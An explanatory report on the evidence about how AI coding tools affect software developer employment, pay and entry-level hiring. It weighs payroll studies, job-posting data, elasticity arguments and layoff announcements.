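Suppose a company takes on 20% more work because of AI. Senior developers now give small jobs to an agent instead of a junior colleague, so the juniors' share of the work falls from 40% to 30%. The juniors also do their remaining tasks 30% faster, so the company needs 1.2 × (30/40) / 1.3 = 0.69 times as many of them, or 31% fewer. The seniors' share rises from 60% to 70% and they work 10% faster, so the company needs 1.2 × (70/60) / 1.1 = 1.27 times as many of them, or 27% more.

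Raymond and Dillon found a pattern like this in the records of 5,414 companies, by comparing those that could add Copilot to an existing contract early with those that had to wait. Hiring of junior staff fell in the roles with the most coding, but hiring of junior staff in other technical roles and of experienced staff did not fall comparably. A change in the company's total work can't explain the difference, because it would affect all groups alike, so the cause must be a change in who does which tasks or in how productive each group is. Managers' expectations may also have played a part, since companies hire for the work they think they will have.

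Automation can raise or lower a job's pay, depending on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the tasks that needed little expertise. Wages fell and employment rose where it removed the expert tasks, because more people could do the remaining work.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises two of their examples. Proofreaders used to spend most of their time comparing a manuscript with the typeset pages, until digital proofs made that unnecessary. The remaining work is closer to copy-editing, and there are fewer proofreaders, who earn more. Taxi drivers used to need detailed knowledge of the streets, until navigation apps supplied it. Their wages fell, and their number rose 209% between 2000 and 2018, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026). Navigation apps were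 not the only cause, because ride-hailing companies also got round the licences that had limited the number of drivers.

If AI writes the routine code that new developers used to start on, the remaining work is mostly design and review, so experienced developers become more valuable and beginners have less useful work to do. If AI instead supplies knowledge that used to take years to acquire, such as the quirks of a programming language, more people can do the job and its pay falls. Chen and Stratton estimated a shift of labour from coding to review, which fits the first outcome better because reviewers need to know the code already.

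Imas explains why partial automation can also make a worker more valuable. In the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, a product's quality equals the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a developer splits eight hours equally among four tasks, and each task's quality equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over one task and does it half as well, she can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to 1 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67, or about 19.

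This effect ends abruptly when AI can do every task in a job. It is also weaker for jobs with few tasks, and employers have more reason to automate those because they can save a whole salary. A junior developer who mostly makes small, well-specified changes has such a job, unlike a developer who also talks to customers and decides what to build.

AI also creates new tasks for people, such as writing the guidance files that agents follow and checking the agents' output. Such work can grow into whole occupations. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970.

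### The case for elastic demand

Bessen (2026) argues that cheaper software will create developer jobs in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, a report for Boston University's Technology and Policy Research Initiative. US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers also rose. Output per developer increased by 150% over the whole period, and Bessen sees little reason why a further 50% increase from AI would reduce jobs.

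The comparison shows that demand for software grew quickly, but it does not measure how demand responds to price. People also bought more software because they had smartphones, faster internet connections and higher incomes. If these changes alone would have raised demand by 6% a year, lower prices would account for the remaining 3.3 points. If prices fell by 3.9% a year, in line with productivity, the elasticity would be about 0.85. The number of developers would still have grown, but each further gain in productivity would have slowed that growth. Speed also matters, because customers need time to find new uses for software. The 150% increase in productivity took 22 years, while AI may bring a 50% increase in two or three years.

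*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* contrasts software with food. Most farm workers lost their jobs to mechanisation because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. The essay also argues that AI is a poor substitute for engineers because people still have to decide what to build and answer for the result. If both points are right, the two conditions for Jevons's paradox hold.

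Demand can be elastic for a century and then stop being so. Bessen's 2019 study made what it calls very rough estimates of price elasticity for three products early and late in their history:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Employment in cotton and synthetic weaving later fell, from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. Bessen also explains the decline by how demand responds to price. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for essential clothes. As the price falls, they also buy it for many other uses, such as curtains. Once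 they have cloth for nearly everything they want, a further fall in price increases sales very little.

Much of the demand for software may still be unmet. Many small businesses run on spreadsheets because a custom program would have cost too much, and the programmer Kent Beck predicts that every small business will become a software company. Beck also says the extra demand might come late, because a company may wait if a program will be cheaper next year. However, cheap experiments also tempt people to start at once.

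### Customers who build their own software

Demirer and colleagues found no rise in total app use with the surge in new apps since early 2025. If demand for software were very elastic, total use might have risen. Their evidence is about consumer apps, however, and much of the demand for developers comes from companies that order software for their own operations.

AI may also change who makes software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines when a company would do better to build a tool than to buy it. A company that buys a tool pays for the subscription, has to connect and administer the product, and takes on the risk of depending on its seller. If it builds the tool instead, it has to do the initial work, check the result, move data, handle hosting and maintenance, and bear the expected cost of failures.

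For example, a department might pay $200 a month for a screen recorder, or $7,200 over three years. With an agent, it might spend $2,500 to write and check a version that does only what it needs, and $100 a month to run it, for a three-year total of $6,100. If there is a 10% chance that this version fails and costs the company $15,000, the expected total rises to $7,600, and buying is cheaper. Agents clearly reduce the cost of writing a tool, but it is much less clear that they reduce the cost of its failures, so companies are most likely to bring simple tools in-house.

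Evidence that companies are building software instead of buying it is mixed. In a McKinsey survey in May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, 32% said their organisation had passed up at least one purchase of software, or an added feature, because its own staff could make an equivalent with coding agents. That share counts skipping one small add-on the same as passing up a major system. Among 13,338 developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who build in-house software, 77% make small scripts and 63% make internal tools, but only 18.6% said they were replacing paid products.

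In the US national accounts, however, software that companies made for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while purchased packages rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But government statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay the developers who make it, so the figure doesn't rise when the same staff build twice as much.

A shift to in-house tools would not necessarily reduce the total amount of development work, because a seller builds a product once for all its customers. If a product takes 1,000 hours to build and 200 customers each spend 20 hours building a simpler version instead, the total rises to 4,000 hours. But if accountants and office managers direct the agents themselves, there will be fewer developer jobs even though more software is built.

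*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* predicts that AI will not let non-programmers take over software development. People had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but non-programmers did not take over. According to the essay, making good decisions about a program and taking responsibility for it were always harder than learning the language. The precedent is less convincing for AI agents, because COBOL users still had to write the program themselves. It is also more convincing for a payroll system than for a screen recorder, whose user can see at once whether it works.

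### Measured elasticities

Nobody appears to have measured the price elasticity of demand for software as a whole. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether demand will grow more than costs fall.

Estimates of price elasticity for individual software products mostly measure people switching between products, rather than changes in total demand. *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data*, an older study of software sales on Amazon, found that demand for the professional version of Microsoft Office responded more to the price of the standard version than to its own price. If one budgeting app cuts its price and wins customers from a rival, its elasticity is high, but total demand for budgeting software may not have changed.

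The closest recent estimate, from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, puts the short-run elasticity of demand for language models just above 1, which they think leaves limited scope for Jevons's paradox. The figure may not carry over to software, because companies use these models for many purposes besides coding and demand usually responds more strongly over several years than over a few months. If the elasticity for software were 1.1, a 30% gain in productivity would raise developer employment by about 3% under the simple formula, but would cut it by 12% if developers' pay made up half the price of software.

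## Employment of software developers as a whole

Nobody has measured the elasticity that would settle the question, so the best evidence about demand for developers is how many have jobs. In the United States the number is still rising. Bessen counts a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a much lower figure, 1,717,800 jobs in 2025, probably because the two counts rely on different respondents. Bessen's figure presumably comes from the Current Population Survey, the only official monthly count by occupation, in which people describe their own work to an interviewer. The Bureau's annual figure relies largely on employers' reports about their staff.

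The number of software developers was already rising before generative AI, so its continued rise does not show that AI has had no effect. Bessen notes that the occupation of "computer programmer" has been shrinking for decades, so some of the growth may also come from people doing the same work under a newer title.

### Who counts as a coder

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) avoids the problem of job titles by grouping occupations by skill. Crane and Soto are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the paper are their own. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates how important computer programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. They set the cut-off at 2.76, just high enough to exclude managers of computer departments, whose occupation scores 2.75. The ten occupations that met the cut-off accounted for about 3.7% of US employment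 in 2022.

O*NET has no programming score for software developers, and its list of their tasks is mostly about planning and meeting clients. The score predicted from that list was 2.28, below the cut-off. Crane and Soto gave the occupation a score of 4 instead, because developers often mentioned writing code when they described their jobs in a 2018 census survey.

The "coders" group is broader than its name suggests. Software developers make up 37% of it, and computer scientists and web developers another 33%. The rest includes programmers, database administrators, some physical scientists and operators of computer-controlled machine tools.

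### A comparison path built from industry trends

Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. Trouble in the industries that employ coders could explain part of the slowdown. About a third of coders work in computer systems design, an industry made up mostly of firms that write and run software for other companies, and it has shrunk since ChatGPT's release.

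To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had kept pace with their colleagues. For each month, the expected growth is

*z = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ*

where *s* is the share of all coders who work in a given industry and *g* is the growth in the number of other employees there. Suppose 60% of coders work in software services and 40% in banks. The number of other employees falls by 2% in software services and rises by 3% in banks. The expected change for coders is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0. If the number of coders actually falls by 3%, the cause must be something that affects coders in particular.

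Crane and Soto chained these monthly figures into a path and measured the gap between the path and actual coder employment. They then tested whether the gap changed at a different rate after November 2022:

| Industries | Yearly growth in coders before | Yearly growth since | Change (points) | Change after allowing for industry trends (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.9 | −3.2 |
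| More than 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The main estimate, in the first row, is 3.2, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 4.5. Industry trends explain a good part of the slowdown in the coder-heavy industries but little of the overall slowdown. In the other industries, adjusting for these trends makes the slowdown larger, because employers there were adding other kinds of staff faster than before.

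Two checks support the method. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the fifth of workers whose jobs are least exposed to AI and found no significant change in most versions. They also applied it to occupations whose history economists know well. American banks employed about as many tellers after cash machines spread as before, because they opened more branches, but the method shows that teller employment fell far behind that of other bank staff. It attributes most of the decline in sewing machine operator jobs to the textile industry as a whole, which had lost business to imports.

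When Crane and Soto made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative but about half lost statistical significance. The result hardly changes when they leave out software developers, so it is not specific to them. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, but a formal test dated the change to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto think the test detected the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. That is possible, but the same objection could apply to their main result.

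### Where the 500,000 missing jobs come from

The paper's best-known number, a shortfall of about 500,000 coders, is a rough calculation. There were about 5.8 million coders in November 2022. If AI lowered their number by 3% a year for three years, about 5.3 million would remain (5.8 million × 0.97³). The interval around the estimate implies a shortfall of roughly 340,000 to 740,000.

The calculation assumes that, without AI, coder employment would have kept growing at its old rate relative to that of their colleagues. It also applies the full 3% from November 2022, although most of the gap opened from 2024 onward. If the shortfall were spread evenly across the group, software developers would account for about 185,000 of the missing jobs.

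The 500,000-job shortfall that Crane and Soto estimate is the difference between slow growth and faster growth, not a count of jobs that AI eliminated. Many would-be coders presumably found other work, and some may use their coding skills there, for example as managers who now build small tools. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI creates by making the economy more productive. AI companies' own hiring of coders is too small to matter much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, and even six times that number would be under 2% of US coders.

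### The figures since then

The computer systems design industry, which employs 29% of software developers, lost 1.2% of its jobs in the year to July 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026) puts the industry's payroll at 2,366,400 jobs that month, down from 2,395,700 a year earlier. More than half of the industry's staff do work other than software development, so the losses may not have been among developers.

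News stories often use the information sector to measure tech employment, and that sector looks much worse. According to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), it had 2.74 million jobs in November 2026, 109,000 fewer than a year earlier and back to its 2015 level. But the sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, and excludes computer systems design. Wolf Street also reports that many of its workers moved to similar jobs at workplaces classified under another industry. The wider job market is also weak. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000.

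Job advertisements have moved in the opposite direction. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, but total postings were about the same as then. Senior roles account for 71% of the latest year's increase, and jobs with AI in the title account for 37%. Companies have kept looking for developers as coding agents have improved, but the rebound is not evidence that the agents caused the demand, since many other things changed in the same months.

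The rebound may already be fading. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) covers open engineering roles at more than 9,000 technology companies around the world. The number of roles grew by 29% during 2024, 15% during 2025 and only 2.5% in the year before the November 2026 report, when it was lower than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired at the 2022 peak.

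Rachitsky interprets the rise in openings and fall in hires since January 2024 as a sign that good engineers are harder to hire. Companies may also be advertising jobs that they are in no hurry to fill. Employment can still grow when hiring falls, as long as more people join than leave. For example, it rises by 29,000 whether 239,000 people join and 210,000 leave or 113,000 join and 84,000 leave, but getting a job is much harder in the second case.

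The Bureau of Labor Statistics has become less optimistic about the growth of software developer jobs. It projected growth of 17.9% over the decade to 2033. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projected 15.8% for the decade to 2034, and its latest figure, for the decade to 2035, is 10%. Such projections are uncertain, but the reductions are large: the latest revision alone lowered the expected increase from 267,700 jobs to 174,700. The Bureau still expects developer jobs to grow much faster than the 3% it projects for all occupations, and it gives the growth of AI products as one reason for rising demand.

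### Evidence from outside the United States

Other rich countries have seen a similar recovery in job advertisements. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, software's share of all postings has risen since January 2025 in most of the large economies it follows, with Germany and France as the exceptions. The rise is steadier in English-speaking countries, where people use AI more. Those countries also share many employers with the US, so they are not really independent cases.

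Denmark has better data because its payroll records cover nearly everyone. Crane and Soto report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that generative AI use had little effect on workers' wages or employment. The study matched payroll records with surveys of workers in eleven occupations, including software developers. This is good evidence that chatbots did not quickly change the pay or hours of people who already had jobs. It is much weaker evidence about people whom companies never hired, and its data predate coding agents.

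### The pandemic hiring boom and its reversal

Software companies hired very fast during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online, and then stopped. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to pay for projects that would earn money only years later. Advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta as people went out again, and a slump in cryptocurrencies hurt another group of employers. Payroll data collected by Crane and Soto show how sharply growth changed:

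| Industry | Yearly growth before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Coder-heavy industries | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Since 2020, employment in the coder-heavy industries has grown about as much as their earlier growth would predict. This is consistent with a boom followed by a correction, with no effect from AI. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed quoted by CIO Dive, attributes part of the weak hiring to overstaffing after the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* makes a similar argument and compares software with banking and finance, which had the second-largest hiring boom and a milder reversal.

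Overhiring is a convincing explanation for the fall of more than half in job advertisements over 2022 and 2023, when AI could do far less of a developer's work than it can now. It is less convincing for Crane and Soto's result, because their comparison path already allows for an industry that hired too many people and then cut back. Overhiring could explain the result only if companies overhired coders more than the salespeople and accountants who worked alongside them. Some companies may well have done so, but coder employment in late 2022 was only about level with its pre-pandemic trend, so there was no obvious national surplus to work off. Leaving out January 2020 to June 2021 barely changes the estimate, and leaving out 2022 and 2023 increases it to 4.4 points a year.

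Higher interest rates are harder to rule out as an explanation. A company that needs to save money can postpone a new product and delay hiring developers, but it still needs people to sell and support the old one. The comparison path would show this as a loss for coders, even though the cause was the cost of borrowing.

### Tax, offshoring and self-employment

A US tax change may have reduced developer employment, since the timing fits and it affects developers specifically. Until 2022, companies could deduct the whole cost of software development, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. From 2022, a law passed in 2017 made them spread the deduction over several years. For example, a company that takes in $1 million and pays its developers $1 million would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it has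 a taxable profit of $800,000 and owes $168,000 at the federal rate of 21%.

Economists disagree about how much the tax change mattered. Crane and Soto cite one study that found it reduced research spending and another, covering more companies over a longer period, that found no fall in companies' internal spending. They also note that coders lost about as much ground outside the coder-heavy industries, where the tax change should have mattered less. Banks and manufacturers also write a lot of software, however, so this is only partial evidence against a large tax effect. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the US in July 2025. If the tax rule had been the main cause, hiring should have picked up afterwards, but payrolls in computer systems design kept falling over the following year.

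Offshoring is a more serious problem for the study because its method cannot distinguish offshoring from automation. If a US bank moves its programming abroad and keeps its other staff, its number of coders falls while its other employment holds steady, just as if AI had replaced the coders. Crane and Soto's own historical examples include a similar case, in which US industries that employed data entry clerks mostly stayed in the country but sent that job abroad.

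The limited evidence here suggests that American companies have not moved a large amount of work to India, the most obvious destination. IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports weaker technology hiring there, with postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support down 24% while postings for other occupations were rising. If American companies were sending much more work to India, technology hiring there would probably be growing. But support work is not software development, and companies could have moved work to other countries, such as Poland or Mexico. Offshoring could also have grown in 2023 and then slowed as AI took over some of the same work.

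Developers may also have left payrolls to work for themselves, perhaps because AI lets one person do what used to take a team. Employers' payroll counts would miss them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026), which includes unincorporated self-employed people, shows employment in computer systems design falling from 2,622,900 in 2023 to 2,579,200 in 2025. So freelancers did not make up for the jobs lost in that industry. Some may have set up in another industry or described themselves as something other than developers, and neither source would show this.

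These explanations can be true together. The end of the boom explains the collapse in job advertisements better than AI does, but AI is a more plausible cause of the gap that widened from 2024, when the tools were improving quickly. It is still unknown how much of the 3 points is due to AI.

### Pay

Developers' pay shows no sign of collapse. The median US software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 2.7 times the median for all occupations. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022 and concluded that the main effect has been on coder employment.

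Average pay is a poor guide to individual pay when the mix of workers changes. A team of five junior developers earning $80,000 each and five senior developers earning $160,000 each has an average salary of $120,000. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $130,000 without anyone getting a raise. Crane and Soto mention this problem but do not correct for it, so individual developers' pay could have weakened even though the average did not.

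Advertised salaries depend less on who already has a job, and they have grown slowly. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that advertised pay for software development rose by 2.1% in the year to December 2025. It later reported that advertised pay for all jobs rose by 2.4% in the year to June 2026, while consumer prices rose by 3.5%. If developers' advertised pay has kept growing at its earlier pace, it is falling in real terms, though about as fast as other workers'.

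### Layoffs blamed on AI

Several companies have announced large layoffs and attributed them to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that these companies are mostly "AI washing", or using AI as a respectable excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. They say that none of the stories they examined of AI-driven layoffs of software engineers held up, all for the same reason, and they describe three from 2026.

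In February, Block, which makes the payment app Cash App, cut 4,000 employees. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams and cited the better models of late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. A data scientist there, who turned down a 75% raise to stay, wrote that she had seen very limited productivity gains.

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65% of the company's new code. But Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had been demanding savings. About 150 of the cuts were in its augmented reality division and covered many kinds of job, whereas a company replacing programmers with AI would presumably cut programmers in every division.

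Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, announced 3,000 cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists linked the cuts to the deals, but the chief executive said none of the cuts had to do with AI and that the company had too many layers of management. The case therefore illustrates how the press reports layoffs rather than a company hiding its motives.

Since March 2025, the notice that New York requires for mass layoffs has included a box for companies to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial problems.

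This is strong evidence against taking announcements at face value, but weaker evidence that AI plays no part. A company that wants to impress investors may talk about AI, while its lawyers see no reason to tick a box on a government form, so the notices may understate the effect as much as the press releases overstate it. A company can also have two reasons for layoffs. Block may have had too many employees and also believed that AI would let it manage without them.

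In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives, published in January 2026 and cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor take this gap as a sign that executives have fallen for a misleading story. They may be right, but workers whose employers cut their jobs in anticipation of AI have still lost them because of AI. Companies may have to hire again if their expectations turn out to be wrong, but not if they were merely early. The survey covers all kinds of staff, so it doesn't show how many of the workers cut were developers.

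The best reply to the argument about pretexts is that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. A company that dismisses experienced developers has to pay severance and loses the unwritten knowledge that people need to direct AI tools well. Hiring fewer people is much easier. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, a tenth of whom leave every year, and it replaces only half of those who go. After three years it has about 857 developers, without having announced a layoff or filed a notice.

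Crane and Soto also suggest that because hiring and firing are expensive, a company that expects AI to do more of the work soon may stop hiring and wait, even before its developers become more productive. Such a slowdown fits their result, but Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms with and without agents would not detect it if both groups were waiting. People who already have jobs would notice little, while those looking for their first would find fewer openings. The clearest falls in employment that researchers have linked to AI are indeed among workers under 26.

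## Entry-level developers

The best-known evidence that AI is closing off jobs to beginners comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows workers at US companies that pay their staff through ADP, the country's largest payroll provider. The first version appeared in August 2025. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026.

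The study covers all occupations, not only software development. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups using ratings, produced mostly with GPT-4, of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed.

The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25.

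### How the 19% is calculated

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

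Only about half of the 19% is jobs lost since 2022, and the rest is growth that happened elsewhere but not in exposed occupations.

A young person who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer also counts twice, because the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one. In November 2022, about 570 of every 1,000 young workers were in exposed jobs and 430 were not. By June 2026, those numbers had changed to about 507 and 473, so total employment in this age group fell by only 2%. Employment in the older age groups grew over the same period, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40. Young workers therefore fell behind, but the 19% figure overstates how many are without work.

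### Young software developers

The paper shows developer employment only in a chart. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. That is a simple fall in headcount, so it is not comparable with the 19%, which is measured against other young workers.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its employment data every month. In the July 2026 release, employment had fallen a lot among the youngest developers, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older ones. This is consistent with slow overall growth in developer jobs nationally.

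Young developers' base pay did not fall, and for a while after ChatGPT's release it grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have cut back most on lower-paid engineers, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

A group can shrink because people leave or because fewer join. For each age group and level of exposure, the researchers calculated a year's hires and departures as shares of the number employed a year earlier. Both rates have fallen almost everywhere since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce, but hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs.

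One objection is that a general slowdown in hiring hurts the youngest group most, even if no employer is targeting beginners. Suppose employers have 400 developers aged 22 to 25, and each year 100 of them turn 26 and 100 new 22-year-olds start. If employers cut hiring by a fifth, the group shrinks to 320 within four years, although nobody has lost a job. The same cut barely changes the number of developers in their forties, most of whom were hired long ago. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research that attributes some estimates of entry-level losses to this effect.

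US companies now hire fewer than half as many software engineers as at the 2022 peak, so the hiring slowdown must explain part of the fall in employment among young developers. It explains less of the gap between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. A slowdown could widen that gap because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later and depend more on hiring after 22. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where people in exposed and less exposed jobs start work at similar ages.

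### How well the gap holds up

To test other explanations, the researchers compared the change in employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between those occupations. They ran the tests on companies present in the data since 2018 and on a larger set present since 2021:

| Workers aged 22–25, most exposed fifth against least exposed | Companies since 2018 (points) | Companies since 2021 (points) |
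|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Adjusted for remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Adjusted for share of graduates | −9.1 (borderline) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| Adjusted for all three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |
| Without computer occupations | not reported | −19.0 |
| Without technology companies | not reported | −16.6 |

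**Interest rates**, which were already rising when ChatGPT appeared, are an obvious rival explanation. The researchers used an existing estimate of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Rate-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the results. The test has limits, because the estimate is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make physical goods, and it doesn't separate young workers from older ones. It could easily miss the effect of high rates on a software company that relied on investors' money.

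Technology companies' hiring boom and the 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development could also explain the gap. But leaving out technology companies reduces it only slightly, and leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes it. This is strong evidence that the study isn't only measuring a slump in tech. The results for other occupations still can't show how much of the decline among young developers is due to AI, because the slump affected developers too. The researchers attribute the developers' decline to several causes.

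Education is the most serious problem, because adjusting for the share of graduates in an occupation shrinks the gap by half or more. Young graduates may have fared worse for reasons other than AI, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of work that graduates learn to do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

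Trends also differed before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed. They then lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those points had erased the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took exposed workers below where they had started. A correction should have stopped at the old level, but the decline continued for more than three years. Even so, the relative decline began in 2020, before ChatGPT could have caused it.

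From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, where many developers work (23.1 points in one and 21.3 in the other). They differ most in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which probably explains some of the difference. The result for all young workers may therefore not apply to the whole country, but the similar gaps in office-based industries make the result more credible for developers.

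The least stable estimates have been those that compare workers within the same company, which removes the effect of anything company-wide, such as a hiring freeze. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported in February that on this basis the decline became significant only in 2024 and reached about 16% by October 2025, and that earlier falls were probably at least partly due to other causes. In the August version, which uses improved occupation codes and fills in missing job titles, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 7%. With the stricter sample rules of the first version it is about 5% and not significant, compared with 11% a year earlier. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up, at 10% then and 12% now.

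The headline 19% does not include such an adjustment. It is easier to understand and doesn't depend on modelling choices, but it can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, and the researchers call it a descriptive fact, not a causal estimate. In their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that no single study should be treated as definitive.

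### Companies that adopt AI

Comparisons between occupations don't show whether the employers who use AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US companies. They counted a company as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so, making up 3.7% of the companies but about 16% of the employment.

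From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and non-adopters. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at non-adopters. Senior employment showed no break. A stricter test compares the gap between junior and senior employment within each company in each quarter across adopters and non-adopters, so a company-wide hiring freeze that reduced both groups in proportion would cancel out. The result was again about 9%. As in the payroll data, the fall came from reduced hiring. Juniors at adopters left less often than before, and slightly more of them were promoted.

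The decline began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have handed much junior work to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, as Crane and Soto do, that employers based their hiring on what they expected AI to do, so the jobs may come back if those expectations were too high. Companies that advertise for AI specialists may instead have already been reorganising in other ways that reduced junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger's evidence makes this less likely, as they found no difference in trends between adopters and other companies before adoption, and no sign that junior employment at adopters was unusually sensitive to interest rates. Their measure misses companies whose staff use AI without a formal decision, and their study covers all junior jobs, not only those of developers.

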